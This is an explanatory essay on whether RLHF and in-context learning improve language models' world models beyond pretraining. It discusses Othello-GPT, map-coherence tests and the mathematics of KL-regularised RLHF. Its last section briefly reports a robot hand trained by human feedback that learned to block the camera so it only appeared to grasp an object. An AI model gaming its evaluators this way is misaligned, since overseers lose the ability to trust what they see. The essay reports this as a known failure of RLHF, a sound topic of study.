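# Whether RLHF and In-Context Learning Add World Modelling Beyond Pretraining on Text

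## What is a world model, and what do pretraining, RLHF and in-context learning do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known method of adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. After training, a user can still change how the model behaves by putting examples or descriptions into the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

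Researchers disagree about how much of the world such a system can capture. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world, and that a network learns a "world model" by learning to predict text. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning hold that a system trained on language alone will never come near human intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sets out both views in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* and notes that "world model" has no agreed definition. RLHF and in-context learning matter to this dispute because neither is plain prediction of existing text. Human raters can favour answers that match the facts, and a prompt can contain patterns that never occurred in the training data. Whether either one adds to a model's picture of the world depends a good deal on what "world model" and "add" mean.

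### Three uses of "world model"

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also describes it as ambiguous. Most of the work discussed below uses the term in one of three senses.

The weakest sense of "world model" is text prediction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, use "world modeling" for the ability to predict what comes next in any document, and they measure it by perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). *From Tokens to States* (2026) formalizes this usage. It defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that takes a state and an action to the next state, and a starting point. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action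 is the choice of the next piece of text, and the rule adds that piece to the text. This is correct, but the rule is trivial, and it is the part that ought to contain knowledge of how the world works. It seems clearer to call this ability text prediction and to keep "world model" for something stronger.

The stronger thing is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the most careful definition of it. Let $w$ be a situation in the world and $\alpha$ the process that turns situations into the network's input. Let $f_1$ be the first part of the network's computation, which turns that input into internal activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ that reads a simplified state of the world off those activations, so that

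$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple function that takes the real situation directly to its simplified state. One can go through the network or go straight from the world, and both routes lead to the same place, at least approximately.

Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. Here the situation $w$ is a reviewer in some mood, $\alpha$ is the writing of the review, $g$ reads a single neuron, and $\varphi$ is the judgement of a human labeller.

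Simplicity matters because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could be used to find almost anything in almost any network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read the same state off the raw input. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because word co-occurrence statistics alone already contain a rough map of geography. The model is "emergent" if the state cannot be read just as simply off the output, that is, if the task did not amount to reporting that state. It is "causal" if changing it changes what the network does. The sentiment neuron meets this last condition, since the network wrote negative reviews when the experimenters held the neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

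This definition leaves actions out. In robotics and reinforcement learning they are the whole point, and there a world model is a system that predicts what an action will bring about. Zhu writes it as a probability distribution

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

the chance of each possible next observation $o_{t+1}$, given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far and the action $a_t$ now under consideration. Quanta Magazine compares such a model to a snow globe that an AI system carries inside itself and consults before it acts. Nothing in the formula requires cameras or robot arms. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained language models to do this in text: given the history of a computer session and the next command, the model writes out what the terminal would print.

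World models in either of the stronger senses come in degrees. Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, who orders models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can calculate what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell thinks language models contain some maps and perhaps some orreries, in this sense, but she knew of little evidence for anything like a simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulates in its output, but that doesn't show what sort of model it has inside.

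### How a system can pass one test and fail another

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect-4 that shows how these senses differ. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns, and play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Each game is written as a string of digits from 1 to 7, one for the column chosen at each move. A move is legal as long as its column has room.

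A model that ignores the record and gives each digit a probability of one in seven has no information about the board. Yet with 1,000 rows, any move it picks is legal in more than 99% of positions. A position is a list of seven column heights, each between 0 and 1,000, and no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3%, of these lists. If the players drop their disks at random, the model will also have close to the best possible perplexity, because no prediction can improve on one in seven until a column fills up.

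The blind guesser therefore does very well at text prediction, even though it cannot tell whether column 4 is full or will be after one more disk. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with *perfect* next-move prediction would have fully recovered the game's rules, but nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee this. They therefore test whether a model can find the continuations, sometimes long ones, that are legal from one position but not from another. The blind guesser finds none of them for any pair of positions.

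A system may also produce correct output without a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that stores every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves with the resulting board. It predicts the result of every move correctly, but saying that it has a model of the game still seems unhelpful to them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a similar but larger machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds a conversation by retrieving replies that researchers wrote in advance for everything anyone might say. Conversely, a network might represent the board in some of its activations but choose its moves using only the others. A researcher who examined the activations would find the board, but the network could still play poorly.

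### What each stage of training does

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokenizer cuts into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In pretraining, the model goes through a vast collection of books, websites, academic articles and computer code, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to lower the loss

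$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_i$ for the token that actually came at position $i$. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.5, the token adds about 0.7 to the loss; if it had given it 0.01, about 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a blind guesser among seven columns has a perplexity of exactly 7. Truth has no place in the formula. A common falsehood in the training text is as good a target as a fact. A model that has had only this training is a base model, and everything after it is post-training.

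RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write prompts and good answers, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, and human raters say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers by how much raters would like them. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the model's probabilities move from where they started. Developers can also replace the reward model with an outcome reward based on a checkable result, such as whether code passes its tests.

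In-context learning involves no training, so the model's weights don't change. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of worked examples followed by an unfinished one, such as *sea – mer, bread – pain, house –*. A capable model continues with *maison*, even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate into French. The prompts in *Qwen-AgentWorld* do this on a larger scale. One of them lists a computer's operating system and installed software, shows a series of commands with their outputs, and adds the condition that the disk has only 2 GB free, so a certain large installation must download properly and then fail for lack of space. The model has to predict how that machine will behave.

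The claim that text limits a model can be about its training data, its training objective, or the channel through which it receives input.

| | What the weights learn from | What training favours | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing documents | High probability for the actual next token | Text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers that people wrote | The same | Text |
| RLHF | The model's own answers and raters' comparisons | A high score from the reward model, less the KL penalty | Text |
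| In-context learning | Nothing; the weights are fixed | Nothing | Text, including the examples in the prompt |

RLHF replaces the objective. It also brings in some new data, though in a very thin form. A rater may have looked up the answer, or may know it from having lived in the town in question, but all that a choice between two answers can pass on is one bit. The channel stays the same, and the model still takes in text and puts out text. (Developers can widen the channel by adding images, but that is a separate decision from using RLHF.)

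*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how much training data can change while remaining text. It uses more than ten million recorded interactions with real software environments, and it turns phone and desktop screens into written descriptions of their contents. Much of the training data therefore records what computers did, whereas ordinary pretraining text more often contains what people wrote about computers.

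### Four meanings of "add"

Suppose a language model answers questions about a long game of this modified Connect-4 badly, but answers them well after a round of RLHF or with a longer prompt. What has the model gained?

The model may have gained information that it could not have worked out from its pretraining text, such as the fact that the grid in this game has 1,000 rows. Or it may have gained an ability, such as keeping seven running counts over thousands of moves, which no prompt and no number of attempts would have got it to do before. A more modest possibility is that it could already keep the counts but did so in one answer out of five, and now does so nearly every time. Researchers call bringing out an existing ability more reliably in this way elicitation.

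The remaining meaning is referential grounding. A model has it if, for example, its "Column 4" refers to a particular column of a particular board because of some connection between the model and that board, without an outside interpreter to supply the link. A model can represent the structure of a game perfectly and still lack referential grounding, since the same structure fits every board on which the same moves have been played.

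The Qwen Team describes its own training stages with the slogan that continued pretraining "injects", supervised fine-tuning "activates" and reinforcement learning "sharpens". In the terms used here, this means that the further pretraining supplies the information and the later stages mostly make its use more reliable. The slogan is a design principle, and other researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning only sharpens. A higher test score alone cannot settle the dispute, because new information, a new ability and more reliable use would all raise the score. To distinguish a new ability from more reliable use, an experimenter has to sample the earlier model many times and check whether some of its answers were already right. Evidence of new information has to come from facts that the pretraining text did not contain or imply. It is hard to see how any score could show whether a model's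 words refer to anything, since philosophers could still disagree about this for two systems that gave the same answers to every question.

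## Does learning from text alone limit what a model knows of the world?

People who say that text limits a language model may mean that text contains too little about the world (the information claim) or that predicting the next token does not make a model use what text contains (the objective claim). To illustrate the objective claim, a law library may hold every judgment on contracts while a student passes the exam by memorising last year's answers. A better exam would help, because the library already has the information. The distinction matters for RLHF and in-context learning. If the information claim is right, a new reward helps only to the extent that it brings in facts from outside. If only the objective claim is right, a better reward might be enough by itself.

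### What text leaves out

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a radical version of the information claim in 2020. They distinguish linguistic form, the marks on the page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a language model cannot learn meaning from any amount of text, because it trains on form alone. Part of their argument concerns referential grounding. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, turn that part into a question about knowledge of the physical world, which is easier to test.

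Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, defend a more moderate version. They treat text as a partial and noisy record of the world. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $x_t$ is what someone writes about it, then

$$x_t \sim P(x_t \mid s_t),$$

which means that the state makes some texts more likely than others. Many different states can lead to the same text, so nobody can run the process backwards and be sure of arriving at the right state. Their example is the sentence "He dropped the glass, and it shattered." A reader can work out that the glass was whole and in someone's hand, and that it is now in pieces on the floor. The sentence leaves out how far it fell.

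Alaswad and colleagues expect text to say little about exact quantities, simultaneous events and private perceptions, but a lot about causes, sequences, intentions and social norms. They add that more data may not remove the ambiguity these gaps leave. Their argument is more convincing for particular facts than for general laws. A model can learn the acceleration of a falling body from physics textbooks, even though descriptions of broken glasses don't give it. But no corpus can supply the height from which a particular glass fell if nobody wrote it down.

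Their other worry is that a model that learns passively from text may mistake correlations for causes. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but handing out lighters would not give anyone cancer. In symbols, $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happened, can differ from $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the chance of $Y$ if someone brings $X$ about. Passive reading gives a model direct evidence only for the first. However, many texts report experiments, in which people did bring $X$ about. Alaswad and colleagues also concede that an explicit world model trained only on passive observations would learn the same false causes, so the worry is about the data rather than language models in particular.

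Their claim about the training objective is more cautious than their title suggests. They accept that researchers have found representations of objects and spatial relations inside language models. But they argue that nothing in the objective forces these representations to be causally consistent or to update correctly when something changes, so the representations may work in familiar cases and fail elsewhere. One model with a good internal map does not refute this argument, because it is about what the objective guarantees.

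They also argue that errors accumulate. If each token keeps the text on a valid path with probability $p$, then $n$ tokens stay valid with probability $p^n$, which is about 37% for $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$. But this calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and models sometimes do recover, for example after reading the error message from a failed command.

### A ball on a box

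Yildirim and Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can give true and relevant answers across a wide range of tasks, and worldly knowledge if it reaches those answers by using a causal world model of real things. Machine translation may involve instrumental knowledge without much worldly knowledge, since a system can learn which French and English phrases correspond without representing what they describe.

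Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it gave the right answer every time. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, GPT-4 answered in eight of ten attempts that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier. Anyone who pictured the objects would give the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may instead compare how plausible the phrases are, based on which words tend to occur together, and that this works for common phrases but gets worse for rarer ones. The test is neat but tiny, since it used only one pair of questions and a model from 2023.

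GPT-4 had also gone through RLHF, which complicates any conclusion about pretraining. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, whom Yildirim and Paul discuss, separate formal linguistic competence (the rules and regularities of a language) from functional competence, which includes knowledge of the physical and social world. They credit language models with formal competence, and their argument relies partly on the difference between base models and models with further training. One could then argue that a model learns grammar in pretraining and gets whatever it knows of the world from post-training.

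Yildirim and Paul doubt that fine-tuning, such as RLHF, adds world modelling beyond pretraining on text. They argue that fine-tuning leaves much of the pretrained network frozen, and that a base model can sometimes match a fine-tuned one if the prompt contains a few examples. The second argument is stronger, because some fine-tuning methods freeze most of the weights but others update all of them.

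They guess that language models acquire worldly knowledge where it is useful enough to justify the computation. A detailed simulation of spilled liquid takes a lot of computation, and a coarse one is enough to tell whether the liquid will run left or right. If the frequent tasks in training need only a coarse simulation, training will tend to produce a coarse one. On this view, we should expect language models to have a decent model of some things and word associations for others.

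### Can prediction recover what produced the text?

Sutskever's position that a network learns a world model by learning to predict text contradicts the objective claim. The usual argument for his position is based on compression. Yildirim and Paul note that a language model's weights are too small to store its training text, so training has to find a shorter description. The shortest description of a body of data is often the process that produced it. For example, a list of all products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 lines, while the rules of long multiplication fit on a page, so a network with limited capacity would do better to learn to multiply than to memorize the list.

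The weakness of the compression argument is that a network can compress the same data in many ways. Given a list of multiplication problems, it could work out the last digit of each product from the last digits of the two numbers, estimate the first digit from their rough sizes, and guess the digits in between. This would compress the list considerably, but the network still couldn't multiply. Yildirim and Paul call it a "leap of faith" to suppose that large language models have recovered causal structure, and they look for evidence in small domains where researchers can check.

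### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known check, and it uses the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times since they were placed.

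Li and colleagues trained their network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable tiles had its own token, and the tokens started as random vectors, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4 or that discs have colours. They trained one copy on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The copy trained on random games proposed an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network.

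To test whether memorisation explained this, they retrained the network on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games not in its training data was still only 0.02%.

They then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They recorded its activations during many games and trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell from the activations whether a given tile was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only use weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of tiles wrong, slightly better than the 27% or more it got wrong with an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, against about 26% for the untrained network. Needing the more complicated probe weakened the case for a world model, which should be simple to read off,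 but Yildirim and Paul report that Neel Nanda later found a linear probe that works.

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations mid-computation until the probe decoded a different board, such as one with the white disc on E6 turned black. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. The network's predictions then changed to match the moves that are legal on the altered board. They averaged 0.12 errors across 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 0.06 across 1,000 that it can't, whereas the original predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors on the altered boards. The result for unreachable positions is more impressive, because the network can't have met them in training.

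Othello-GPT thus has a world model in the stricter sense, and a causal one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The objective claim would be false if it meant that next-token prediction *cannot* produce a world model.

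Yildirim and Paul raise three caveats about applying the result to ordinary language. The training games covered a small domain densely, and nobody knows whether even the largest collections of text cover bigger domains well enough. Othello also has building blocks that can be listed and given a token each, whereas a kitchen has no such list and people can describe it in many ways. Finally, a world model learned this way may take a lot of computation to run. The protein model they mention partly addresses the first caveat. Researchers at Meta trained it to fill in missing amino acids, and a linear probe could then tell which amino acids touch one another in the folded protein. But the model doesn't address the second caveat, because amino acids also form a short list.

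A list of Othello moves also determines the board completely, so the experiment is not evidence against the claim that ordinary writing leaves out information about the world.

### Street maps and orbits

In the paper with the blind Connect-4 guesser, Vafa and colleagues also tried their tests on a real city. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. They trained one only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under slightly altered distances (to imitate traffic), and a third on random walks through the streets.

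| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection, read by a probe | Two routes to the same point treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models score very well on the older measures in the second and third columns. But two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can legally continue in exactly the same ways, so a model with a coherent map would treat them alike. The model trained on shortest routes did so for one pair in ten. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional mistakes don't explain this, because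 true routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

The defects matter when a route includes unexpected detours. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a random detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The model trained on random walks still produced a valid route 97% of the time when half of all turns were detours.

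Both copies of Othello-GPT took the same tests. The copy trained on random games did well and kept playing near-perfect games after detours. The copy trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as a detour occurred.

All these networks had the same objective, so something else must explain the difference, most likely the data. Random play covers far more situations than expert games or taxi routes do, and a network can predict sensible moves and routes without learning what lies off them. The random datasets were also far larger, so the experiments do not separate variety from quantity. People who write are presumably more like taxi drivers than random walkers, which weakens the case that a network can recover the world from their texts by prediction alone.

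Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a model by what it learns next. Somebody who knows Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on positions, velocities and masses. They therefore train a model further on many small artificial datasets $D$, in each of which the right answer depends only on the state of the world, and look at its predictions $\hat m_D$ for new inputs. If $\phi(X)$ is the state that input $X$ describes, then in the simplest case they measure

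$$\Pr[\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)],$$

the chance that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and, separately, the chance that inputs in different states get different ones. A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect score on the former and zero on the latter.

This avoids a weakness of ordinary probes, whose success depends on how the researcher labels the state. For example, linear probes do much better on Othello-GPT when discs are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

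In the main experiment, researchers trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point. The forces were badly wrong, and the formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law, in which force falls with the square of the distance. The formula also changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In a parallel experiment with Othello, the models generalised according to which next moves were legal rather than the board position. This fits the claim about the training objective rather well, since the models were trained to predict the next move.

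In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to a more mundane cause, the way the orbit experiment encoded position. It had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token and a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. The trained network had learned only a crude map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. A network needs to measure distance to compute a force that depends on it. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

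The researchers then gave the network exact coordinates instead of tokens, and added noise during training to make it less sensitive to small errors. The network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the immediate past, it developed representations of Newton's forces. Fitting an ellipse requires a long stretch of the orbit, while Newton's equation needs only the current position and the one before, so the network could no longer use the easier method of fitting ellipses. The training goal was always prediction, but the kind of world model the network learned depended on the input format and how much of the past it could use. However, researchers who already knew Newton's law chose these changes, and language models still use tokens and long contexts.

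A network can also contain better rules than it applies. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions from five planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles. The training data gave the networks extra help by marking which actions were impossible and including questions about how each sequence ended. Standard transformers classified over 99% of the training sequences correctly but only 24% to 58% of longer ones. The researchers then queried the same networks about short sequences and wrote the answers up as explicit rules. An ordinary planning program used those rules to solve 98% to 100% of new problems.

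### Models trained on ordinary text

Early evidence of world modelling in language models trained on much of the internet was modest. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour words with how people perceive colours, and found a correlation of roughly 0.2. Yildirim and Paul find this underwhelming because colour has a simple structure and people write about it so much. They expected larger models to do better, and cite experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick prompted GPT-3 with a few examples of colours.

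Vafa and colleagues gave eight large models puzzles about three people in three seats, with statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave the models pairs of statement sets that allowed the same arrangements, and asked which further statements were possible. A coherent model would always give the same answers for both sets. GPT-4 gave matching answers in 21% of cases, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so in 53%.

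Alaswad and colleagues invented a game called FLUX for a similar purpose. Two players take turns doubling or halving one number in a row of five, and numbers that reach zero disappear. The Shrinker wins if a single number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened by move 15, the length of the row decides the winner. A language model translated the written rules into a simulator, and a simple reinforcement learning agent practised in it for 30,000 games. The agent won 79% of its games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and those models won 11%. Their prompts contained only the rules and the current board. Invalid moves account for the remaining 10% of games.

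Alaswad and colleagues call the comparison illustrative, and the headline figures are misleading. Only the agent had practised. As Shrinker, the language models won 6% to 14% of their games against the trained agent, while the agent won none in that role against a trained opponent. The Amplifier results are more informative. The language models won 10% to 16% of those games, and a player who moved at random won about 10.5% against the same opponent. The language models also named positions in the row that no longer existed, which looks like a failure to keep track of the board.

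A lack of information can't explain either result. The seating puzzles are complete as written, and the rules of FLUX were clear enough for a language model to turn them into a working program. The information claim is hard to deny for things that people seldom or never write down, such as exact measurements, private perceptions and the height of that glass. But that is a much narrower claim than saying a text-trained model cannot know how the world works.

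The claim about the training objective holds up in the form Alaswad and colleagues give it, which is that next-token prediction can produce a coherent world model but doesn't guarantee one, and that accurate predictions are weak evidence of one. The models in the seating and FLUX tests have all been superseded, and newer ones may well do better. But GPT-4 had already been through RLHF when it treated equivalent descriptions differently four times out of five, so RLHF as OpenAI then practised it was not enough to make the model coherent.

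## How can human feedback reward a correct picture of the world?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict common falsehoods as well as facts, but in RLHF a person who knows which answer is true can reward it. How much this improves the model's picture of the world depends on what the person knows and on what the model already tended to answer. The mathematics of RLHF shows fairly exactly how these two factors combine.

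### From comparisons to a reward

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer.

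The pairs then served to train a reward model. The usual method, known as the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a chance of about 73%. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

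$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where $r_w$ is the score it gave the winner and $r_l$ the score it gave the loser. If it put the winner ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it put the winner behind by 2, the loss is about 2.13. Training lowers the loss, so the scores come to match the raters' choices.

This formula has no term for truth either. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, not how wrong the other one is. If nine out of ten raters prefer the first answer, the gap is about 2.2, whether the second answer misdates a battle by a year or invents the battle.

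### The objective and its optimum

In the last stage, the language model trains to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $r(y)$ is the reward model's score. The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model shifts probability towards answers that used to be unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that shift. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$ and measured the shift from the supervised fine-tuned model. Most versions of InstructGPT also had an extra term that rewarded them for still predicting pretraining text well.

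Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best strategy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

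The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective makes the $\pi_0$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

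Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a weak penalty amounts to treating this evidence as close to absolute truth, while a strong one makes the update modest. The evidence is about which answers raters approve of, so it is evidence about the world only to the extent that their approval is.

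Korbak and colleagues note that, instead of training the original model, a developer can sample answers from it and discard the unacceptable ones. If the filter keeps each answer with probability $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward available, the surviving answers follow the optimal distribution $\pi^*$ exactly. Ideal RLHF therefore gives the same answers as the original model with this filter applied.

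### A worked example

Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. A model initially gives probability 0.6 to "yes" (a popular falsehood), 0.3 to "no" (the truth) and 0.1 to "I don't know". Let $\beta$ be 0.5. One rater knows the truth and another believes the falsehood, and both give half marks for "I don't know".

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward from informed rater | Result | Reward from misinformed rater | Result |
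|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| "No" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.06 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

For the informed rater, multiplying the three starting probabilities by $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$ gives 0.6, 2.22 and 0.27. Dividing each by their total of 3.09 gives the results in the table.

The informed rater may have added information or only made the model use what it had more reliably, depending on why the true answer started at a probability of 0.3. If the weights already encoded that the visible wall is a myth, and the model repeated the myth because people often do, the reward brought out existing knowledge. If the pretraining text had left the question open, the rater supplied a fact. The final probabilities are the same in both cases.

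The formula also shows what happens to answers that the model almost never gives. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}.$$

If $a$ starts with a probability of one in a billion and $b$ starts near certainty, they become equally likely only when the exponential reaches a billion. That requires a reward advantage of $\beta \ln 10^9$, or about $20.7\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the advantage is about 10.4, which under the Bradley-Terry model means raters prefer $a$ by about 32,000 to one.

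InstructGPT's $\beta$ was much smaller. At 0.02, the required advantage is only 0.41, which means raters would need to prefer the rare answer just 60% of the time. In theory, then, the penalty would hardly have stopped InstructGPT from learning such an answer. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, and InstructGPT's training scored about 256,000 of them. Even if all of them had been answers to the same question, the chance of a one-in-a-billion answer turning up would have been about 1 in 4,000. Training can sometimes approach a rare answer in stages, if half-right answers score higher than wrong ones and come up more often than the right one, but a single obscure fact seldom has such stages.

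Real training also stops well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain how the average reward rises during training, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula is more useful for showing what RLHF pushes towards than for predicting where a particular training run ends up.

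### What a rater can pass on

The misinformed rater in the table lowered the probability of the true answer from 0.3 to 0.06, and nothing in the method could have detected the mistake. Feedback conveys facts only to the extent that raters know or check them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists many reasons why that extent may be small. Raters share common misconceptions and have false memories. Employers often pay them per example, which encourages haste, and some raters have a chatbot do the job, so their comparisons may come from another language model.

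More time does not always help raters find errors. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They also describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, so they rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the object, and it learned to move between the object and the viewer. Similarly, someone who compares two fluent paragraphs about an unfamiliar subject can judge little more than whether they seem correct, and may also favour the one that agrees with their own opinion.

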